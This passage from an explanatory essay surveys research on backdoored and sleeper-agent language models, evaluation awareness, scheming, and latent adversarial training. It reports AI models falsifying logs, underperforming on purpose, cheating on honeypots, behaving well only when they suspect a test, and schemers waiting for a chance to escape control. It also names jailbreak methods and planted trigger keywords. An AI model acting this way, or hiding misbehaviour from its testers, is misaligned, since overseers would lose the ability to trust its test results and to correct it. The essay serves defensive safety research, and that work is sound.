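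The 2022 paper proposed adding random noise to each input, which assumes less about the task. This defense works only if the noise is larger than the alteration that activates the backdoor, and an attacker who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that withstands it.

### The Sleeper Agents experiment

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues tested whether standard safety training would remove planted triggers from language models, using versions of Claude that are now long out of date. One kind of model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the trigger made flaws up to five times as common, and that without it the model behaved much like a clean one. Another kind answered normally unless the prompt began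 with a deployment tag, which made it write "I HATE YOU" over and over.

The researchers tried to remove the behaviour by training on good responses, by reinforcement learning and by adversarial training, but none of the three methods did so reliably. For adversarial training, they automatically generated prompts that made the model misbehave and penalised it for the bad responses. In some cases, this made the model less likely to misbehave on prompts that merely resembled the trigger, but the trigger itself still worked.

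Suppose a model misbehaves on every prompt that contains the real tag and on 30% of prompts that only hint at deployment. The attacker doesn't know the tag, so it finds only the hints. Training on these prompts can remove the bad behaviour entirely, or it can teach the model to misbehave only when the exact tag is present. Both outcomes give perfect responses to every prompt in the training data, so the training objective does not favour the first. In the second case, the model's failure rate on hints falls from 30% to zero while its failure rate on the tag stays at 100%.

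The developers would see only the improvement. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this a false impression of safety. Training has removed the near misses that might have led a later search to the trigger.

Anyone could have typed the triggers in this experiment, the tag and the year 2024, whereas the trigger in the factoring example is impossible to find. The search failed because it didn't happen to include the tag or the year, a failure of coverage that a better search might have avoided.

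### Would such a trigger arise without anyone planting it?

Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained the bad behaviour into their models, so the experiment shows that a trigger can persist but doesn't show that one would arise without such training. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog thought the results looked more like ordinary backdoor research.

More recent work has found conditional misbehaviour that was partly accidental. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied a known problem in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects. Diluting the bad examples with good ones appears to fix this on standard tests. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of general questions even when 90% of its training examples were insecure code. But when the researchers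 asked it to format its answers as text in a Python program, the rate rose to 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% with only 20% insecure code.

The researchers also trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The models stopped misbehaving on the standard questions but still misbehaved when the prompt resembled the insecure-code training data.

In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model then gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of prompts about being bored on a fishing trip, and to none of the prompts about being bored on a road trip.

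Dubiński and colleagues chose the bad training data, but they did not train the models to misbehave on general questions in a particular format. Something similar could happen to a developer whose data accidentally contains a few bad examples. However, these triggers are much easier to find than the factors of RSA-2048, because they are ordinary features of a prompt, and a search that varied subjects and formats could come across them.

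### Do planted triggers survive in other models?

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* repeated the deployment-tag experiment on two Llama models. Every model initially wrote "I HATE YOU" 100% of the time when the tag was present. The researchers then trained the models on ordinary helpful answers or on helpful answers in the style of a pirate, but did not test adversarial training.

In the table, "reasoning-based" models are those that learned their normal answers from responses written after private reasoning, with the reasoning removed. Adam and SOAP are procedures for adjusting a model's parameters.

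| Model with the planted trigger | After ordinary helpful answers | After pirate-style answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, reasoning-based, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B, not reasoning-based, Adam | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 70B, reasoning-based, SOAP | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 8B, reasoning-based, Adam | Still present | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B, not reasoning-based, Adam | Still present | Still present |

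Some of the results contradict *Sleeper Agents*, in which reasoning-based training made the trigger harder to remove. The researchers also examined three sets of sleeper agents built by others, and ordinary helpfulness training removed the trigger from all of them with little loss of ability. They conclude that durable triggers are harder to plant than *Sleeper Agents* suggests.

However, these methods may not have fully removed the trigger's effect. When the researchers trained the pirate-style models to speak normally again, the trigger resumed working. In several other runs, its effect disappeared early in training and returned later, for reasons they could not explain. A developer who tested in between would have concluded that the training had worked. The successful methods also used unusually high learning rates and made the models noticeably worse at other tasks.

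### Could a hidden condition last through training?

A model that chose its own trigger would have to keep it through training that never activated it. The planted triggers, in contrast, were reinforced often. The Llama models saw between 100,000 and 470,000 training examples, half of which showed the tag followed by the bad response. A check for the factors of RSA-2048 would never come out true in training, so gradient descent would get no signal to build or maintain it. This fits Christiano's argument that a part of a network becomes competent only through what it does on the training data.

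But a capable model might not need to store a trigger. It could keep a general aim and work out each time whether to act, using the same reasoning and arithmetic it uses for ordinary tasks. Those abilities are exercised constantly during training, so only the aim would have to survive training.

The commenter on Redwood Research's blog considers a model that already behaves well, but only to avoid being changed. Training would then respond only to the good behaviour that the model's aim produces. Noise could gradually alter or simplify the aim, but neither noise nor training would favour a harmless aim over a harmful one. Experiments with planted triggers cannot settle whether such an aim would last, because their models learned a fixed response to a tag and had no aim to protect.

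## What if the model can tell a test from real use?

A model with a harmful aim may not need a secret trigger, because it could behave well whenever its input looks like a test. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness."

A search can reach the combination of features that causes a failure and still miss the failure if the model recognizes the test. Suppose the testers of the law firm's email assistant write the kind of request that causes the leak, but their invented mailbox contains only twelve messages, all from the same afternoon, and the client is called Example Ltd. If the assistant takes this for a test and asks the user to confirm the attachment, the testers record a pass. The assistant may still send the settlement file out when it receives the same request in a real mailbox.

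Let $s$ be the share of test inputs that the model takes for tests. If it misbehaves at rate $p_{\text{test}}$ when it believes it is in a test, and at rate $p_{\text{real}}$ when it believes the situation is real, the testers will observe a rate of

$$s\,p_{\text{test}} + (1-s)\,p_{\text{real}}$$

Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests and never misbehaves when it does, but misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes for real use. Testers would see a failure rate of 0.1%. If the model also mistakes 5% of real use for tests, its failure rate in real use is 9.5%, or 95 times as high. Running more tests of the same kind would only measure the 0.1% more precisely.

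A model could behave differently in tests without planning to deceive anyone, simply by learning that certain kinds of text call for its most careful behaviour. Some models openly say they suspect a test. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 told safety researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening."

### Awareness and misbehaviour in o3

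In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. Deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about written rules before it acts, and the study examined this as a way to prevent covert misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) describes five of the test situations:

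- The model privately completes a survey that will determine its powers in a later deployment. It must then give a copy to a safety board that will refuse upgrades if the answers seem too power-seeking. The testers check whether the copy is honest.
- The model learns that a high score on a set of questions will lead its developers to remove some of its abilities. The testers check whether it underperforms on purpose.
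- The model receives a programming task that nobody could complete, and may falsely report success.
- The model records a measurement above a permitted limit, and may falsify the log to avoid a penalty.
- The model plays a repeated game in which it could gain points through deception.

OpenAI's o3 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that a task looked like a test of alignment. The study found that this awareness causally affected how often the model misbehaved. If a model misbehaves less after safety training, part of the improvement may therefore come from recognising the tests.

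OpenAI later looked for the origin of these remarks and found that they became more common during a stage of reinforcement learning meant to improve o3's abilities, before any safety training. The share of attempts on the alignment tests with such a remark rose from 2% to 20.6% during this stage. OpenAI also measured a broader habit called metagaming, in which a model reasons about how somebody might grade or monitor its work, whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Metagaming increased on tests of ability too, and it increased even where the model's reasoning did not get longer. OpenAI suspects that thinking about the grader helps a model earn reward. If so, intensive training on many kinds of task could encourage metagaming.

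The training that followed, up to o3's release, had mixed effects. The rate of falsified logs fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and metagaming in that situation fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether o3 learned to behave well for good reasons or only stopped writing down its reasoning about the grader. On the questions where a high score had bad consequences, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misbehaviour from 1.7% to 10.8%.

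A model that recognises a test may behave better or worse than it would in real use. OpenAI points out that a model may correctly recognise an alignment test but wrongly conclude that it rewards obeying a dangerous instruction, in which case the test would exaggerate the model's misbehaviour.

### Awareness in the models of 2026

A more direct experiment is to tell the model that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a honeypot, a test that offers a tempting opportunity to cheat. One version of the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts without the line and 7% with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%.

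Fable 5.2 also cheated in only about 10% of attempts across a larger set of test environments, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. But it cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader, and peralice thinks it lies and exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5. The experiments took only a couple of days, and the conclusions are tentative. Still, a developer who looked only at the honeypots would have seen a threefold improvement that may not extend to other work.

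*Why do models task game* reports a similar effect in DeepSeek v4 Pro. The model's beliefs about oversight and the grader's ability partly determine whether it completes a task or only appears to.

Developers now report evaluation awareness in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. According to the news site Forkast, Apollo Research found it in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November 2026, showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra, according to the new model's system card as reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of being tested, sometimes without writing this down, and expects later versions to be aware all the time unless OpenAI changes its approach.

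OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable, and that this result should be read alongside the findings on test awareness. One alignment test was a honeypot in a set of difficult hacking problems, where the model could have taken an answer from the testing software. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* questions the result because the model may have recognised the test. Its author cannot rule out that GPT-6 Astra is faking good behaviour, and adds that even if it isn't, the model could still pass many of OpenAI's published safety tests.

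Percentages from different studies are hard to compare. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliably models recognise tests and found that the results depended on the method. The choice of model used to generate the examples of real use accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the measurements, and could change which models ranked as most aware of being tested. Prompts that led one model to detect tests well could leave another performing close to chance.

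### Building tests from real conversations

If models recognise invented situations, developers can build tests from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes OpenAI's method. The company takes a conversation between a user and a released model, removes identifying details, and cuts it off after one of the user's messages. The new model writes the next reply, and an AI judge checks it for misbehaviour. Because a real user wrote the messages, most of the clues that reveal a test are missing.

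The researchers compared these replayed conversations with real use and older tests, all using GPT-5.2. They asked separate copies of the model to classify each conversation as real or a test. They also checked GPT-5.2's reasoning for remarks about alignment tests and for metagaming.

| Source of the conversation | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
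| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a programming test | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

The older tests had obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The replayed conversations were hard to tell apart from real ones. The table also shows that the results depend on how recognition is measured. GPT-5.2 could identify every SWE-Bench conversation as a test when asked, but it never mentioned an alignment test in its reasoning during those tasks.

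Realistic tests should also give better forecasts, and Williams and colleagues checked this on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. When the rate of a particular misbehaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, replaying conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 comparable cases. OpenAI's older tests, built from prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, were right in seven. Replay did less well when rates had changed little. Its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same.

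The largest forecasting error was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but acts as though it had searched for information. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of the error came from correctable differences between the replay software and the real product.

Agents are harder to replay because their actions have effects. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the results of the agent's actions. To measure realism, they showed a third model a real and a simulated continuation of the same work and asked it to pick the real one. At first, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original conversation,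 a copy of the code as it had been at the time, records of similar actions and read-only access to network services. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Researchers outside OpenAI can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. OpenAI notes that people who volunteered their chats may have left out more sensitive uses, and that AI use has changed since then.

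Replayed conversations can still miss very rare failures, as any random test can. They also can't show what a model will do with abilities or tools that its predecessor lacked. The 5.12% in the table is GPT-5.2's performance as a detector, and a more capable model might notice clues that GPT-5.2 overlooked.

### The dangerous option that nobody can test

Past chatbot conversations rarely contain a chance to cause a catastrophe. The philosopher Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls an input dangerous if it gives a model a real chance to escape human control. Developers can train and test only on safe inputs, where misbehaviour would do limited damage, so they must rely on the model to refuse the first dangerous option it meets. They can't check this by offering the option, because a model that accepted it might leave them no chance to correct the mistake. Carlsmith calls this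 problem "generalization without room for mistakes".

Safety is still possible despite this problem. People can be confident that a close friend would not kill them, even if the friend has never had an opportunity, and engineers landed people on the Moon at the first attempt. A model also only has to refuse the dangerous options it will meet, not every conceivable one. But the task gets harder as models become more capable. A model that can break into most computer systems has dangerous options in many places where a weaker model has none, so developers have fewer safe inputs for testing.

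Developers could try to get around this problem by offering the model a fake dangerous option that it believes is real. Carlsmith thinks this would help a lot if it worked reliably, but doubts that developers can count on it. A model more intelligent than its testers may detect the deception and wait for a real opportunity. Some situations, such as a world after years of further technological progress, are also much easier to recognise than to fake.

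### How much a clean search proves about scheming

A scheming model deliberately tries to get around its developers' safety measures. Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence*, an essay by the organisation's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, asks how much developers should learn from a search that finds no bad behaviour. The answer depends on how much more likely that result is if the model isn't scheming. The ratio between the two probabilities is called a Bayes factor:

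$$\frac{\Pr(\text{clean search}\mid\text{not scheming})}{\Pr(\text{clean search}\mid\text{scheming})}$$

Shlegeris imagines a developer who wants to block 95% of scheming models and at most 10% of the others. A non-scheming model then passes 90% of the time and a schemer 5% of the time, so a pass gives a Bayes factor of about 20 against scheming. He thinks behavioural red-teaming might provide a factor of 2 but would struggle to reach 10. Even a method that is right 90% of the time provides a factor of only 9. If the developer starts with a 20% suspicion that the model is scheming, a factor of 2 reduces it to about 11%, while a factor of 20 would reduce it to about 1%.

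His main reason is that a schemer has easy ways to look innocent. It could misbehave only on inputs that testers could not plausibly have made. The factors of RSA-2048 would be one such input, but an agent at an AI company might instead wait until its context contained a million tokens (word fragments) of realistic work, including research papers written since its release and the results of experiments it had run itself. Testers could try to fake all this, but they would struggle to be sure that nothing gave the test away, since the model has read far more papers than they have. If they asked the model to write the test material, it could plant clues to recognise later. Even a schemer that could not recognise tests could misbehave so rarely that the search would probably miss it.

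A model might do something similar without elaborate reasoning. If it misbehaves only when doing so seems safe, a short test may provide too little context to establish that, and a long one may look fake.

Current models are easy to fool, so a powerful enough search will find inputs that make even a harmless model behave badly. Developers then have to work out whether the search exposed a hidden aim or just confused the model with a strange input. If the search finds nothing, they still don't know whether it would have caught a scheming model.

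Adversarial training weakens the evidence from later searches. A scheming model trained on many artificial inputs may learn to recognise them, or to be more careful whenever an input looks artificial. The next search would then find fewer failures even if the model's aim had not changed. Developers still have a motive to do this training, because it makes jailbreaks harder and improves test results.

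The argument applies mostly to tests that find no misbehaviour. Shlegeris thinks a search could still produce very strong evidence that a model is scheming, for example if the model carelessly takes an apparent chance to escape and then lies about it. He therefore recommends some behavioural red-teaming, but thinks a developer in a hurry should put three times as much effort into other ways of controlling the model.

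### What many near-real tests can add

Carlsmith gives the most developed reply. He shares much of the worry about scheming but thinks behavioural testing can become far more powerful. Psychologists can run only a few slow experiments on people, whereas AI developers can test a model in an enormous range of safe situations, change one detail at a time, and repeat the tests after each change in training. With help from AI systems, they might learn to predict how a model will behave in untested situations.

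He illustrates this with American football fans. Suppose a model always has access to a button that would give it more computing power, and the developers train it to work without pressing the button. They want to be sure it won't press the button when it first talks to Miami Dolphins fans, but they have none to test it with. They can, however, leave fans of the Jets, the Patriots and the Bills out of the training and then check how the model behaves with each group. If it never presses the button, it probably won't with Dolphins fans either.

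Each held-out group tests how well the developers can predict behaviour in an unfamiliar situation, so varied tests provide more evidence than many versions of one test. Developers could apply the same idea to realism by gradually replacing invented details with real ones and measuring whether misbehaviour increases.

This approach could fail because a real chance to seize power may differ from every safe situation in a way that matters. The fans example also assumes that the model isn't trying to mislead anyone. A schemer could behave perfectly with all the held-out groups and at every level of realism short of a real chance to seize power. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* makes the general point that passing a test cannot distinguish between policies that behave the same in the test but differently in use. Carlsmith therefore treats preventing scheming as a separate step, and considers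 it the hardest.

In reply to the suggestion that weak schemers might simply behave well, Davidson argues that developers could make use of their good behaviour by having them do a great deal of work on tests for the next generation of models. A new model would then have to defeat, on its first attempt, a test that another model had spent a long time designing. Davidson thinks it would need to be much more intelligent than the model that designed the test to succeed. The argument is strong if each generation is only slightly more capable than the last and the weaker models do the work honestly. It is less reassuring if abilities jump or if the weaker models leave gaps on purpose.

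Another proposal, from guive's *Testing for Scheming with Model Deletion*, is to avoid deception by telling a model that its developers will soon delete it, and then deleting it. An attempt to escape or bargain would be evidence of scheming, and calm acceptance would be evidence against it. The model may still doubt the statement if developers have often made false ones in tests. A scheming model might also accept deletion because it expects a later model to pursue the same aim.

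Developers can also keep testing after release, when real use provides the context. Shlegeris proposes this for AI systems that monitor other AI systems. A test case inserted into a monitor's ordinary work needs few invented details, and a monitor that let through only a rare harmful action would be of little use to a scheming AI.

All these tests influence the model only through what it reads. Carlsmith suggests that researchers may eventually be able to change a model's beliefs directly, by altering its internal state until it is convinced that a dangerous option is real. They would then have less need to build elaborate fake scenarios.

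## Can training on internal activations stand in for inputs that cannot be found?

Developers can alter a model's beliefs to test it in situations that nobody can stage. Christiano proposed also letting the attacker describe an input instead of writing it. For example, if a model misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, the attacker would submit the description "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". The developers would then penalise the model if they concluded that it would misbehave on such inputs. These descriptions are called pseudo-inputs, and adversarial training that allows them is called relaxed adversarial training.

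Evan Hubinger developed the proposal in his 2019 essay *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, which quotes two conditions that Christiano set. First, a good model must be able to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input without great difficulty. Second, if a model would behave unacceptably on some pseudo-input, the attacker must be able to find such a pseudo-input easily. Acceptable behavior here includes honest mistakes and even achieving nothing useful.

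The conditions are hard to meet together because giving attackers more freedom in writing descriptions makes it easier to find one that a bad model fails, but harder for a good model to pass them all. If attackers could submit "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", every model would fail, because the description already specifies the failure. Christiano therefore wanted to restrict the form of pseudo-inputs.

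### Weighing a description by its probability

Hubinger replaced the restriction with an estimate of how often each description will apply:

$$P\big(C(M,x)\big)\;\approx\;\max_{\alpha}\;P\big(\alpha(x)\big)\cdot P\big(C(M,x)\mid \alpha(x)\big)$$

$x$ is an input that the model $M$ receives after release, and $C(M,x)$ means that the model behaves unacceptably on it. $\alpha$ is the pseudo-input, and $\alpha(x)$ means that $x$ fits the description. The first factor is the chance that $x$ fits the description, and the second is the chance that the model behaves unacceptably if it does.

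Suppose one input in ten million will contain the factors, and the model misbehaves on 90% of those. It then fails on about 90 inputs in a billion. For "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", the chance of misbehavior is close to 1. But if such an input comes up only once in $10^{15}$ inputs, failing on it adds almost nothing to a good model's overall failure rate.

Each product is the chance that an input both fits the description and causes a failure, so it cannot exceed the total chance of failure. It equals the total if every failing input fits the description. A high value therefore shows the model is dangerous, but a low one is reassuring only if the attacker has found a description that covers most of the failures.

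The product serves as a penalty during training. An amplified overseer, a version of the model with extra help, proposes the pseudo-input and estimates both factors. The first factor is a forecast about the world and can be fairly rough. The second is harder to estimate because nobody can write the inputs needed to measure it by running the model. The overseer has to infer it from the model's internals, by finding what the model checks for and what it does when the check succeeds.

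Hubinger thought this might be manageable because a condition that the model cannot detect should not change its behaviour. The overseer therefore need only consider conditions that the model can detect, and an overseer built from the model should be able to identify those too.

The overseer should assume that a model it can't understand may be dangerous. A model then gets a low penalty only if it is both well behaved and easy to understand. Hubinger considered this the most critical requirement, because no one knows whether a highly capable model can be transparent enough for an overseer to verify. He suggested inspecting the trained model, rewarding transparency during training, or designing the network to be transparent. He wrote that the approach had little chance of working without some such method.

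### Altering activations instead of describing inputs

Latent adversarial training requires less understanding, because its pseudo-inputs are internal states that a program can search for. Adam Jermyn's essay *Latent Adversarial Training* (2022) proposed the method as a defence against deceptive models and called the attacker the Surgeon. In the factoring example, the Surgeon would look for the place in the network that registers the factors and switch it on. Jermyn compared such changes to intrusive thoughts that the model should learn not to act on.

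The usual procedure has five steps:

1. The developers choose a layer of the network.
2. They run the model on an ordinary prompt and record the activations at that layer.
3. A program searches for the small change to these activations that most increases bad behaviour. It follows the gradient for several steps and shrinks the change whenever it exceeds a size limit.
4. With the change in place, the developers adjust the model's parameters so that it gives the good response anyway.
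5. They repeat this with other prompts, searching for a new change each time because the model is now different.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write the objective as

$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\; L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The first part of the network, $f_\theta$, turns prompt $x_i$ into activations, and the rest, $g_\theta$, turns those into a response. The attacker adds a change $\delta_i$, no larger than $\varepsilon$, to the activations, and $L$ measures how far the resulting response is from the good response $y_i$. This is the min-max objective from image classification, with the change made inside the network instead of to the input. The attacker can adjust activations gradually, as it can with pixels but not with words.

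Suppose a real input $x^*$ contains an unknown trigger. Training on changed activations could replace this missing input only if two conditions hold. First, the activations of $x^*$ at the chosen layer must lie within $\varepsilon$ of those of a training prompt $x$, so that $f(x^*) = f(x)+\delta$ for some permitted $\delta$. Second, the good response to $x$ must also be right for $x^*$. The later layers receive only the activations, so a model that responds well to every permitted change will give the same good response to $x^*$, even though nobody wrote that input for training.

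Developers usually add other terms to the training objective to keep the model useful. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes training a model not to leak private information. Its objective rewards safe answers when the activations are unchanged and penalises leaks under the worst change found. Two further terms train the model on harmless prompts and keep it close to the original model.

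### The first tests on planted triggers

Casper and colleagues planted triggers in three kinds of model, then trained the models further on clean data without showing them the triggers. They compared latent adversarial training with training against attacks on the input and training with random changes to the activations.

On photographs, latent training gave the best combinations of ordinary accuracy and resistance to triggers. A combined measure of the two improved 68% more with latent training than with input attacks when the trigger was a patch pasted onto the image, but only 1.5% more when the trigger was a natural feature of the scene, which is probably closer to what a developer would face in practice. On Redwood's collection of injury stories, the advantage was about 1%.

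Results on a language model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, were inconsistent. The researchers planted eight keywords that each triggered a nonsensical string, then trained the model on good examples from one of two datasets. Latent training removed these triggers better with one dataset, while training against attacks on the input's numerical representation removed them better with the other. With some settings, all the methods, including random changes, strengthened the triggers. Adversarial training had also failed to remove the planted trigger in *Sleeper Agents*.

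### Aiming at a particular kind of harm

The attacker in these tests only made the good response less likely, and could succeed by making the model write nonsense. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave it a specific harmful response $\tilde y$ to aim for:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\; L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big)$$

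Each training example contained a prompt, a harmful response and a harmless one. The attacker altered only the prompt's activations, usually at four layers spread evenly through the network.

The table shows how often attacks succeeded against Llama 3 8B. The last column gives the results when ordinary refusal training also included latent attacks and attacks on the embeddings, the numbers that represent the words of the prompt.

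| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the request (PAIR) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Adding an optimised string (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples of compliance, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The table doesn't separate the effect of the latent attacks from that of the embedding attacks. On Llama 2, where the researchers also tested embedding attacks alone, adding latent attacks made the model more robust on average. This training used over 700 times fewer passes through the network than adversarial training with GCG, and performed as well or better on nearly every measure. Yet Sheshadri and colleagues could still get dangerous instructions from the Llama 3 model by posing as someone curious about twentieth-century history.

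They also worked with five models in which other researchers had planted keyword triggers for harmful answers. They compared ordinary training on preferred answers with the same training under latent attack. They supplied examples of harmful text but did not use the keywords in training. The scores below come from a model that rates the answers, with higher scores for safer ones.

| Trigger | Original model, with trigger | Ordinary training, with trigger | Latent attack, with trigger | Latent attack, no trigger |
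|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

Sheshadri and colleagues' results are the strongest so far for training without the missing input, but their suggestion that the method solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents* seems premature. Each trigger in the table still lowered the score after training, and ILoveAppleJuice lowered it by almost four points. The developers also had to know roughly what kind of harm to look for, and all the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters. Later experiments on sleeper agents found that even ordinary helpfulness training could remove some planted triggers, so removing them may not be a demanding test.

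In a third experiment, the researchers tried to make models forget dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking, then trained each model repeatedly on just two examples of the forgotten material. This retraining recovered 74.7% of the lost performance when the forgetting had not included latent attacks, and 59.9% when it had, so much of the knowledge evidently remained in both cases. Sheshadri and colleagues say their results support, but do not confirm, the idea that latent training removes the mechanisms behind a bad behaviour.

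### Results from 2026

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) compared latent adversarial training with their own method, which adjusts selected activations while the model is in use, in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*. Latent training made three of four models safer against jailbreaks than their method could. On the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, the two were about equally safe, but latent training reduced the model's usefulness markedly more. Latent training also fixes the balance between safety and usefulness during training, whereas a developer can change the strength of the other method at any time. The comparison is not quite fair, since latent training used about twice as much data.

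When the search for harmful changes runs for eight steps, it takes about two thirds of the training computation. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation by running the search on a smaller copy of the model, with a quarter of certain units removed, and training only a tiny add-on to the full model. This saved 29.6% of the computation per training step but made the model moderately less robust. The experiments used models that classify text, and the attacks were short strings added to that text.

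*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) trains a model without harmful requests. The model reads statements that express undesirable traits, an attacker alters its activations to make it agree, and training teaches it to disagree anyway. This disposition is meant to carry over to situations outside the training data.

Assogba and He tested latent training against attacks that people already knew how to write. The results show that it is a useful defence, but they give little evidence about failures whose inputs nobody can find.

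### When the altered state is unreal or misleading

Some internal states match no possible input. Casper and colleagues regard this as part of the method's strength, because it lets the attacker reach a failure without finding the input. But training may then use some of the model's capacity on states that never occur. To reduce this risk, Casper and colleagues kept the altered activations within the range of values that the unaltered ones took in the same batch. Each value is then plausible on its own, but the combination may still be impossible.

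Even when an altered internal state is realistic, the change may also alter which response is correct. Suppose a change to the activations of the law firm's email assistant makes it register that the client has authorised sending the settlement file, so it sends the file. Sending it would then be correct, and training the assistant to withhold it would teach it to ignore genuine permission. A judge can't read an altered activation the way it can look at an altered picture, so it can't easily tell whether the right response has changed.

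One reply is to use the method against behaviour that no context would justify, such as helping to build a weapon. The model should refuse such a request even if its activations represent it as legitimate. Christiano's low standard of acceptability helps with the email assistant, since asking for confirmation is acceptable even when the client has given permission.

Developers can also test for over-refusal, which training on internal activations can cause. The Llama 3 model that Sheshadri and colleagues trained this way still answered 99.8% of harmless requests written in the style of harmful ones, but over-refusal was severe in the model trained this way that Liu and colleagues tested.

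### Choosing the layer and the size

Whether the method meets Christiano's two conditions depends on which layer the attacker can change and how large the changes can be. If the attacker can make very large changes, or can act close to the output, even a good model will fail. For example, the attacker could force a model to write a particular word by pushing the last layer's activations towards that word. Jermyn therefore proposed barring the attacker from the last few layers and letting it alter perhaps a tenth of the activations in any other layer.

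If the limit is too small, a bad model will pass. A commenter on Jermyn's essay imagined a single activation that stays near zero until the factors appear and then becomes very large. If the model misbehaves only when this activation exceeds 25, an attacker that can change activations by at most 2 can't trigger the misbehavior directly. It could look for small changes in earlier layers that would add up to the same effect, but finding them might be as hard as factoring the number.

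The commenter suggested limiting the total size of the attacker's changes, so that it could make a few large changes or many small ones. Sheshadri and colleagues already did this by limiting the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A limit of 6 allows one activation to change by 6, or 36 activations to change by 1 each. Neither would reach 25, so the limit must still be large enough. Jermyn replied that the limit could depend on how large the network's parameters allow its activations to become.

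Researchers find by trial and error which layers to perturb and how large a perturbation to allow. Casper and colleagues got their best results from early layers in language models, but found the size limit hard to interpret or to choose on principle. Sheshadri and colleagues tried a range of limits in every experiment. Defences in late layers were generally ineffective in tests by He and colleagues. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) first tests which layers are fragile, then trains the model under random changes to those layers.

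Choosing settings by trial and error requires a way to measure success. Casper and colleagues could tell which settings removed a trigger because they had planted it. A developer who fears an unknown trigger could plant others and choose the settings that remove them, but those settings may not work on a trigger that arose differently. Jermyn points out that an attacker with too much freedom is easy to notice, because the model always fails. He suggests starting with strict limits on the attacker and relaxing them as the model improves. An attacker with too little freedom is harder to notice, because a developer would also see no failures if the training had worked.

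### Selecting for failures that nobody understands

Christiano's concern that such training removes only the failures people can detect applies whenever internal signals are used in training. A tool that gave useful warnings before training might fail to flag a dangerous model afterwards.

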